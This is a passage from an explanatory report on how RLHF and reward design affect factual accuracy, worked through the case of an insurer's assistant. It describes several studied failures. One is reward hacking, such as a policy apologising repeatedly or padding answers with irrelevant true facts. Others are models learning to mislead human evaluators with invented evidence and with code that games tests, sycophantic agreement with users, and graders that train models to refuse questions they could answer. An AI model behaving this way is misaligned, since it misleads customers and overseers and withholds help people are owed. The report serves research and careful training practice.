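The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model, and the peak comes at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). Because a model stood in for people, the experiment shows how training against one reward model can lower the score from another, but it doesn't measure how far human ratings would have fallen.

Newer work suggests the early improvement isn't guaranteed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the shape of the curve depends on whether the reward's errors favor the answers that training makes more likely. A reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. But if a reward model's errors all favor confident wording, quality can decline from the start.

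*Better Call Reward* (2026) recorded a decline at its earliest checkpoints. The researchers trained a legal model with GRPO on a reward that stood in for accuracy, and tested three early versions on 84 questions they had held back:

| Training step (of 476) | Reward | Correct answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.0073 |

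A test of 84 questions is small, but comparing the model's answers to 320 questions before and after training leaves little doubt that training made it less accurate. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which would probably have made them more impressive to a customer.

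Training can exploit a silly flaw in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologized persistently, and the training run collapsed.

The KL penalty is the usual first defense, but it is weak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it acted much like early stopping, giving no better quality for the same amount of drift. The legal model had lost a third of its step-15 accuracy by the time its measured divergence reached 0.007, so a limit on divergence would have had to be extremely tight to help.

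Early stopping works if the decision to stop is based on something other than the reward. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that even together, the reward and KL curves don't show the decline, and that companies often skip a separate evaluation or run it only at the end. The insurer should grade a few hundred validation answers as right, wrong or declined every 15 steps or so, and go back to the best version once wrong answers increase. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends fresh human judgements on held-out queries, adversarial prompts and calibration checks.

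Developers can also use new human judgements in training. Reviewers compare answers from the current policy, and the developers refit the reward model to those comparisons, so it can learn to give a low score to an answer with eight apologies in a row. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated refitting slows over-optimization, though each round helps less. It also reports over-optimization in DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

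### Whether this stage adds anything after SFT

Even if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves the insurer's assistant wrong on a quarter of its questions, reinforcement learning may not help. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO on public data, controlling for difficulty. It studied structured generation, which means producing output in a required format, and concluded that room for improvement alone is not enough for reinforcement learning to help.

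The most precise numbers come from Sagtani and Garg's *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They generated 1,877 tasks in which a model must diagnose a failed training job. A program gives partial credit for each correct part of the answer. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 1,200 correct sample answers, then ran 60 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. They also ran GRPO on a second copy that had not been trained on the sample answers.

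| Average score | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 30.9% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings | 34.0% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 37.0% |

GRPO improved on SFT by 0.22 points on the types of hard task chosen in advance, but this gain could be due to chance. On the unfamiliar tasks, the gain was 0.33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

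Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that this happened because the remaining errors were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that SFT had not fully solved, three attempts got identical scores, so GRPO had little to compare. The small model, short run and perfect sample answers may also have limited what GRPO could add. Still, the insurer's outdated deadline is a consistent error of this kind. If SFT has taught the assistant to say 30 days every time, no group will contain a 21-day answer for GRPO to reward.

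GRPO did much better on tasks where results varied between attempts. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Microsoft and Hugging Face on business agents in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. The researchers first ran Qwen3.8 27B several times on each candidate task and kept 187 on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The reward depended on whether the company database ended up in the right state. After 50 steps, the average success rate on 507 other tasks rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent.

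The number of tasks the agent completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it completed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a similar pattern with Olmo 3 7B on competition mathematics, where most problems the model had failed in all 32 attempts before training stayed unsolved afterwards. According to *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), supervised fine-tuning helps more than reinforcement learning on the hardest questions.

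Training against the reward can still help when a model has learned a company's facts but doesn't recall them reliably. *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026), one practitioner's account of a single project, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned a company's names for pieces of equipment. It answered correctly when asked for "the tag", but made up a plausible name when the question left that word out. More SFT had not closed this gap, but GRPO did so with about 250 lines of hand-written reward code and a quarter of a pass over the data.

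A company that has no program to check the model's answers can use its sample answers to compute a reward. In RLSR, which Wang, Wong and Belkin published in October 2025, the model writes eight answers to each query. An embedding model converts each answer and the sample answer into vectors, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two. The researchers tested this on three base models with two sets of 100,000 examples. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on one of the sets, with the smaller of their two embedding models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

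| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| SFT | 21.0% | 54.3% | 72.9% |
| RLSR | 26.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% |
| SFT, then RLSR | 30.7% | 56.6% | 72.7% |

Adding RLSR after SFT raised the win rate by nearly 10 points and the TruthfulQA score by 2.3 points, which brought TruthfulQA back to about the base model's level. MMLU did not change. Wang, Wong and Belkin write that the results confirm both factual and stylistic improvement, but they base this on the win rates, which don't measure the two separately.

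RLSR alone did better than SFT on both knowledge tests. This agrees with *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), which compared reinforcement learning and SFT by training a model on the same mathematics problems with each. Reinforcement learning brought small gains in mathematics and a slight loss on knowledge tests. With SFT, both the gains and the losses were larger.

Rewarding similarity would be risky for the insurer. "You have 21 days from the day your documents arrive" and the same sentence with "30 days" probably have almost identical vectors. A wrong answer in the house style could easily score higher than a correct one in different words.

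Neither Microsoft's study nor RLSR used human preferences as the reward, so their gains can't be credited to human feedback. They do suggest a cheap test the insurer can run before paying for this stage, which is to have the tuned assistant answer each training query eight times and grade the answers against the terms. A reward for accuracy can help on the queries that get both right and wrong answers, because it can favor the right ones. Where all eight answers wrongly say 30 days, the insurer should correct the sample answers or put the clause in the model's input.

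## Whether answers that people prefer are more often true

The argument that RLHF makes a model more accurate has three premises: people prefer true answers to false ones, a reward model fitted to their choices scores true answers higher, and training makes the model give higher-scoring answers. The third premise is the safest, because training favors higher-scoring answers even when the resulting assistant is wrong 64 percent of the time. Reward models add mistakes of their own, but they do learn what raters prefer, so the argument depends mostly on whether raters prefer true answers.

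The formulas for the reward and for the result of training combine into a simple condition. If a share *p* of raters chooses the true answer over a false one, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Training to the optimum then changes the odds of the true answer as follows:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}}=\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training makes the true answer to a question more likely if more than half of the raters choose it, and less likely if fewer than half do. Raters who prefer the truth on average can therefore still make the assistant less accurate on some questions. In the table, the insurer's assistant starts out 60 percent accurate on every question, *β* is 0.5, and raters judge 80 questions fairly well and 20 hard ones badly.

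| | Raters who choose the true answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary questions | 65% | 60% | 84% |
| 20 hard questions | 30% | 60% | 22% |
| All 100 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Overall accuracy rises by 11 points, but the assistant now misinforms nearly four in five customers who ask hard questions. The raters can't reliably judge answers to these questions, and customers probably can't either, so few would complain.

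### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The best-known evidence that RLHF improves truthfulness comes from InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote its sample answers and ranked its outputs, four to nine at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how many of the resulting models' answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions were true, and how many were both true and informative. The table gives these figures for the models with 175 billion weights, along with others calculated from them. In the last three columns, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was certain.

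| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False | Told to decline: true and informative | Told to decline: true but uninformative | Told to decline: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 3% | 72% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| SFT | 27% | 24% | 49% | 21% | 65% | 15% |
| RLHF | 75% | 0% | 25% | 59% | 36% | 6% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 69% | 2% | 29% | 32% | 30% | 39% |

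With the ordinary prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced false answers mainly by replacing them with uninformative ones. RLHF replaced them with informative true answers, a large gain for a method that used only people's rankings. The results were less consistent when the prompt included an instruction to decline if unsure. The model trained with RLHF alone gave the fewest false answers, but InstructGPT gave more than twice as many as the SFT model. The two RLHF models differed only in that OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training to preserve its other abilities.

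A second test covered customers' tasks in which the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries. Labelers marked whether each answer contained made-up information. A chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives the rates as 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent for SFT and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT. (The paper's text gives 21 percent for InstructGPT and doesn't explain the difference.) SFT alone cut GPT-3's rate by four fifths, and InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, made things up at least twice as often as the SFT model, though people usually cite its improvement over GPT-3.

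Labelers nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest SFT model 73 percent of the time. One likely reason is that OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training. It asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Length may also have contributed, because labelers gave each answer a single yes-or-no mark for invented content, and a longer answer has more room for it. The invention rates also combine models of three sizes.

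The second test matters more than TruthfulQA for an insurer that puts its terms in the assistant's input. Amatya and colleagues also cite earlier research in which standard RLHF made models less factual.

### How a firm tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much ten kinds of error lowered the overall scores people gave to 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts from 1 to 5, another group marked the errors, and a regression estimated the effect of each kind of error on the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request lowered it much less, so training a model on such scores can reward guessing over refusing.

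In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
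| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the reverse order of their accuracy. The sample included only about 60 answers per instruction, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 2 and 25 percent is far too large to be chance. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

These crowdworkers' instructions told them to check answers using Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

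Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68). They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this second finding preliminary because the models differ in many other ways.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

A customer might write, "I think I have 30 days to cancel, is that right?" An assistant that says yes to please the customer is being sycophantic, which means putting approval ahead of the truth.

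*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer predicted people's preferences in data that Anthropic used for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used a regression to predict people's choices from these comparisons. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer truthful answers. They were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the strongest predictors. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

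The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, mostly because the correction included no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

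Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. In the table of 100 questions, raters likewise do well on average but poorly on the questions that matter most. However, the researchers had chosen each answer that agreed with a misconception because it scored highest of 4,096 attempts, so crowdworkers would probably have chosen ordinary flattering answers less often.

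Training on these preferences had a less clear effect. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistaken belief. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's wrong attribution of a poem. But the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human preferences can be only part of the cause.

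*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 published versions of open models from five families, covering the stages from base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with any post-training did. An insurer that starts with a finished assistant should therefore expect this behavior before it collects any preferences.

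In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and don't ask how people perceive it. This is a fair criticism of claims about flattery, but it matters less for accuracy, because an assistant that changes a correct answer of 21 days to 30 is wrong however the customer perceives the change.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

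The experiments on raters show which answers people prefer, but not the effect of training a model on those preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that effect with 150 hours of human evaluation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the main task, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on two different rewards. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, made with no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. A separate model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each task, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

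New evaluators then judged 250 tasks per dataset without knowing which version of the model had produced each answer. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
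| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. For the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often after training than if they had tossed a coin between the two answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so laziness wasn't the cause. But most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument.

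The model had become better at arguing for wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version contradicted itself less and made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it presented invented statistics as a quotation, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Strong model judges share this weakness to some degree, since invented citations also misled Claude Opus 4.6 most often.

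In the programming tasks, the trained model's wrong code often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

The experiment used small models from 2023, and Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time or skill. But it used a standard training method and real people, and nobody designed the rewards to produce deception. If an insurer's model gets higher approval ratings after preference training, the insurer should treat the rise as a reason to check the model's accuracy again.

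### Confidence after preference training

Wrong answers do less harm if the model's confidence helps people identify them. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The calibration error was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after. OpenAI did not report the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF separately.

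The training formula shows how preferences can cause such a change. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60 percent on each of a set of questions and is right on 60 percent of them. If raters lean toward the same familiar answers, those answers might score 1 point higher than the alternatives. At a *β* of 0.5, training would raise their probability to 92 percent. The model's top answer to each question would stay the same, so it would still be right 60 percent of the time and would be overconfident by 32 percentage points.

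The damage that RLHF does to a model's calibration may be partly reversible. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that they could largely correct it in one model by adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. But customers see the model's words rather than its probabilities, and raters influence those words directly.

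Human feedback can also make a model too cautious. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model hedged even when the answer was clear. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. To teach calibration rather than a uniformly firm or cautious tone, raters have to reward caution only when the answer is likely to be wrong.

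Yao and colleagues found that when a user objects and names an alternative, most current post-trained models give up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. So if a customer asks "Isn't it 30 days?" and the assistant changes its answer, the customer can't tell from the change whether the first answer was doubtful. Post-training can still produce a model that often declines to answer, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on more than half of the SimpleQA questions.

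### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

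OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, probably made the problem worse. The company did not publish a test of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change it caused. OpenAI's account is also about flattery, and the company did not report in it whether factual accuracy fell.

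OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users like it. An insurer that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on customers' approval.

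### Giving raters a way to check

Defenders of RLHF can fairly reply that most of these raters were hurried or lacked the facts, and that better judgements would give better results. There is good evidence that optimization can favor the truth when the reward does. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness itself, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers from it for each of the hardest misconceptions, and picked the best. When the Claude 2 reward model made the selection, about 75 percent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent when the selection always favored the truth.

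Adding raters of the same kind helps only when most of them are right. If each rater independently chooses the true answer 65 percent of the time, a majority of five chooses it 76 percent of the time. If each chooses it 30 percent of the time, the majority chooses it only 16 percent of the time.

Knowledgeable people who check carefully find many more errors than crowdworkers do. In the normally worded answers, Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors nearly five times as often, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of effort. Careful judgements can also lose their value during training. Wen and colleagues' first reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. Those people had judged arguments written by humans or by GPT-4. The arguments of the model being trained may have had faults that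 the reward model had never learned to recognize, so experts should also judge that model's answers during training.

Even reviewers who have access to a source miss errors, because they have other priorities or too little time. This happened with InstructGPT's labelers, who had the source text for each summary, Hosking's crowdworkers, who could search the web, and Wen's evaluators, who had the whole passage. Giving a reviewer 20,000 tokens of insurance terms would probably help little, but if the software shows clause 7.1 beside the answer, the reviewer can compare 21 with 30 in a few seconds.

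Other models can help people check a model's answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers about passages that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. The software also marked which quotations appeared in the passage, a check that would have exposed the invented quotations in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The insurer can cheaply add the same check to its reviewers' screen.

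In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticize code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, though the models also reported bugs that did not exist. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers have rarely tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that preference training seems to produce.

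Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores depended more on specific errors when they marked those errors first than when they gave only a score. The insurer can therefore have reviewers mark each claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the terms before they choose between answers. It can also train on these marks. Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where annotators marked the faulty parts of an answer and each kind of fault had its own reward. Marking each claim separately helps keep reviewers from overlooking a wrong deadline because they like the tone, but a reviewer who doesn't know the correct deadline may still mark it wrongly.

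Before the insurer trains on its reviewers' preferences, it can test whether they tend to prefer true answers. Staff who know the terms write pairs in which one answer is true and the other contains a single error. In half of the pairs, they give the false answer the more confident wording. They then mix the pairs into the reviewers' normal work. The share of pairs on a topic in which reviewers choose the true answer estimates *p*. With 100 independent choices per topic, a result of 60 percent is just distinguishable from an even split.

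Topics should be narrow, because a good average for "cancellation" can hide a bad result for short travel policies. If reviewers choose the true answer less than half the time on a topic, training on more of their preferences would make the assistant less accurate. The insurer should leave that topic out of preference training until reviewers can check the answers.

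## Rewards that check facts

A developer can reward an answer for making claims that a program finds to be true, instead of asking people which answer they prefer. A confident tone then doesn't raise the score by itself. But the program makes mistakes, and the rule that turns its results into a score can encourage a model to guess, refuse to answer, or pad its answers.

### From an answer to a score

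Suppose the insurer's assistant tells a customer: "You have 30 days from the day your documents arrive. There is a £25 fee. Home insurance usually covers fire and theft." The terms allow 21 days and don't mention a fee. A typical checker scores this answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Here there are four: the 30 days, the starting day, the fee, and what home insurance covers.
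2. A search fetches passages related to each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. It should support the starting day and the statement about home insurance.
4. A formula combines the marks into a reward. The simplest is factual precision, which is 2 out of 4.

Reinforcement learning repeats these steps for every answer the model samples, so the checker has to be fast. VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence, needed about two minutes per answer. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds.

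*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the first step. Its checker compares the whole answer with up to eight passages and scores it 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The example scores 0 because "30 days" contradicts the terms. If the assistant changed that to 21, the answer would score 1 despite the invented fee, because the terms don't mention fees and so don't contradict it.

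Short questions with a stored answer are easier to check. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that exact matching rejected correct answers that were worded differently, and that training with it as the reward brought only marginal gains. The researchers instead used Qwen2.5 72B to judge whether an answer meant the same as the stored one. In a sample of 200 answers from before and after training, the judge accepted none that people rejected, and its agreement with people rose from 89 to 95 percent. Agreement should have fallen if the trained model had learned to fool the judge.

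### When declining pays

Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one *b* and a refusal *c*. A model that is right with probability *p* earns more on average by answering than by declining when:

$$p>\frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

Under the usual test scoring, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so guessing always raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks they already use, rather than add separate tests for hallucination. They propose 1 point for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the insurer deducted 9 points for a wrong deadline, answering would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 90 percent.

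*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used different scores, which gave some credit for declining to answer.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test scoring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Yue and Vance | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Heavy penalty for errors | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
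| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

KnowRL's full reward also includes a point for following the required format, plus the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. According to Amatya and colleagues, the fact check gives wrong answers partial credit, which can lower the threshold from two-thirds to as little as one half.

Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 300 SimpleQA questions. Training cut its wrong answers from 234 to 173 and raised its refusals from 61 to 122. It got 5 questions right both before and after training. When they changed the score for declining from 1 to −1, the trained model gave 236 wrong answers. Training without the fact check resulted in 182 wrong answers, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the model for declining. On a Chinese version of the test, the model gave fewer wrong answers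 when trained without the fact check than with it.

Under the rule that Chen and colleagues used, answering can never earn a higher reward than declining. Only the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, encourages the model to keep answering. With the penalty's weight, *β*, at 0.001, even a 1 percent chance of error could make a fully trained model decline nearly every time. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any test of general ability. When they compared penalties, a *β* of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this.

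With those precautions, training reduced wrong answers on short questions. PopQA asks about facts that range from famous to obscure. Out of every 100 questions, Qwen3-8B originally got about 20 right and 71 wrong. After training, it got 18 right and 27 wrong, and declined 55. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 62 percent, though the abstract describes this as 44.4 percent fewer wrong answers. When the researchers made both versions guess, each got about 20 percent right, so training had not reduced the model's ability to answer correctly.

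Rewards like these seem to teach a model very little beyond recognizing its own uncertainty. Yue and Vance did 814 training runs with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. They compared the trained models with untrained ones that followed a simple rule of answering each question 32 times and declining when the answers disagreed too much. Training with the correct answers did no better than this rule on new questions. The grader's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred. Yue and Vance attribute this to the fact that a reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives, and that the grader isn't available for new questions.

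A grader that rejects correct answers across a whole topic can train a model to refuse questions on that topic. One grader that lacked the correct answers was too lenient at its default setting, and the models it trained learned to answer everything. At a much stricter setting, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about capitals of former states. The Llama model it trained then refused 98 percent of the held-out questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly. Models trained by graders that had the correct answers refused at most 2 percent of such questions.

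Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem. An insurer could have the same problem if its judge lacked the policy terms and marked, for example, every answer about short travel policies as doubtful. The insurer should therefore count refusals separately for each topic.

### Fewer errors or more padding

Long answers give a model other ways to raise its score. FLAME (2024) first fine-tuned a model on its own answers to factual questions, so that the sample answers would contain few facts the model had not already learned. It then used DPO on pairs ranked by factual precision. On biographies, the reported share of supported facts was 47.9 percent, compared with 42.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. FLAME's supervised stage alone had reached 49.5 percent, so the gain came from the better sample answers, and the preference stage lowered the share by 1.6 points.

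FactAlign, also from 2024, used KTO. It labeled an answer as good if its F1@100, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, was above the model's average. It also labeled individual sentences. FactAlign reported a gain of 24.8 points in F1@100 for a model with 2 billion parameters.

FLAME ranked its training answers in advance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model kept writing new answers, and the program checked them during training. For an answer with *T* claims, *S* of them supported, the reward is:

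$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,[\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

The last term equals *μ* if a judge prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise. The main model used *λ* = 0 and *μ* = 0.1.

The first term rewards padding. An answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, scores 8/11, or 0.73. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises the score to 0.89, but adding 20 true statements about something else raises it to 0.90. The padded answer scores higher than the original even if it loses the 0.1 for quality. In an early experiment, the researchers' model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

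They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, with win rates against the model before this training.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
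| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate because it included more general facts that were true but less relevant. With the quality term, precision still rose by 23 points and the number of supported claims by 23 percent. No person checked these results because the researchers considered the estimated cost of $4 per answer too high.

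Chen and colleagues got their gains by reducing the number of claims the model made. Qwen3-8B's biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False or unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval stayed almost the same, going from 54.7 to 53.9 percent.

They also trained the same model with VeriScore's precision as the reward. That lowered the share of unsupported claims in biographies from 76 to 52 percent, but the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 42.2 percent. Training with a reward for general quality, as scored by a model judge, left biographies with more unsupported claims than before.

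### Rewards meant to bring out more right answers

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model that reads the evidence with a count of word pairings. Its method, CorVer, finds the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often they appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points for a count of zero and 0.1 for a count below 5, and gains 0.1 for a count of 20 or more. The researchers checked a sample of 700 sentences by hand and found that 24 percent of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81 percent of those with a count of 20 or more. A separate reward compares the final answer with a stored one.

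CorVer raised the accuracy of six models on all five tests of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average rose from 40.7 to 45.5 percent. The counts contributed to such gains. A smaller Llama scored 66.2 percent on trivia questions when trained with them and 59.6 percent when trained without them. That model's reasoning also became slightly more precise and slightly longer, with 1.70 facts per answer instead of 1.54.

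But CorVer penalizes a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than refusing. The main results give only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from answering questions that the models used to decline. Fan and colleagues also trained models with KnowRL's reward, and these did worse on average than the untrained models. That comparison disadvantaged KnowRL, which teaches models to decline, because refusals earned no credit.

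Counting words would be a bad way to check the insurer's deadlines, because its archived emails would favor the outdated 30 days.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, added a description of the model's knowledge to the prompt. They had the model answer each training question six times, then chose one of four descriptions based on whether any answer was right and whether all six agreed in meaning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus an amount from −2 to 2 that depends on the description. As the paper defines it, this second amount is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't make declining score higher than guessing.

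In FAITH's last step, another model corrects the answer using retrieved Wikipedia passages. On the datasets used for training, the complete system, built on Llama 3 8B, correctly answered 74.3 percent of the questions classified as known. It improved this measure by an average of about 10 points across four datasets, while the published gain from reinforcement learning without retrieval was 1.2 points, so most of the improvement probably came from retrieval.

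### Five methods, retrained

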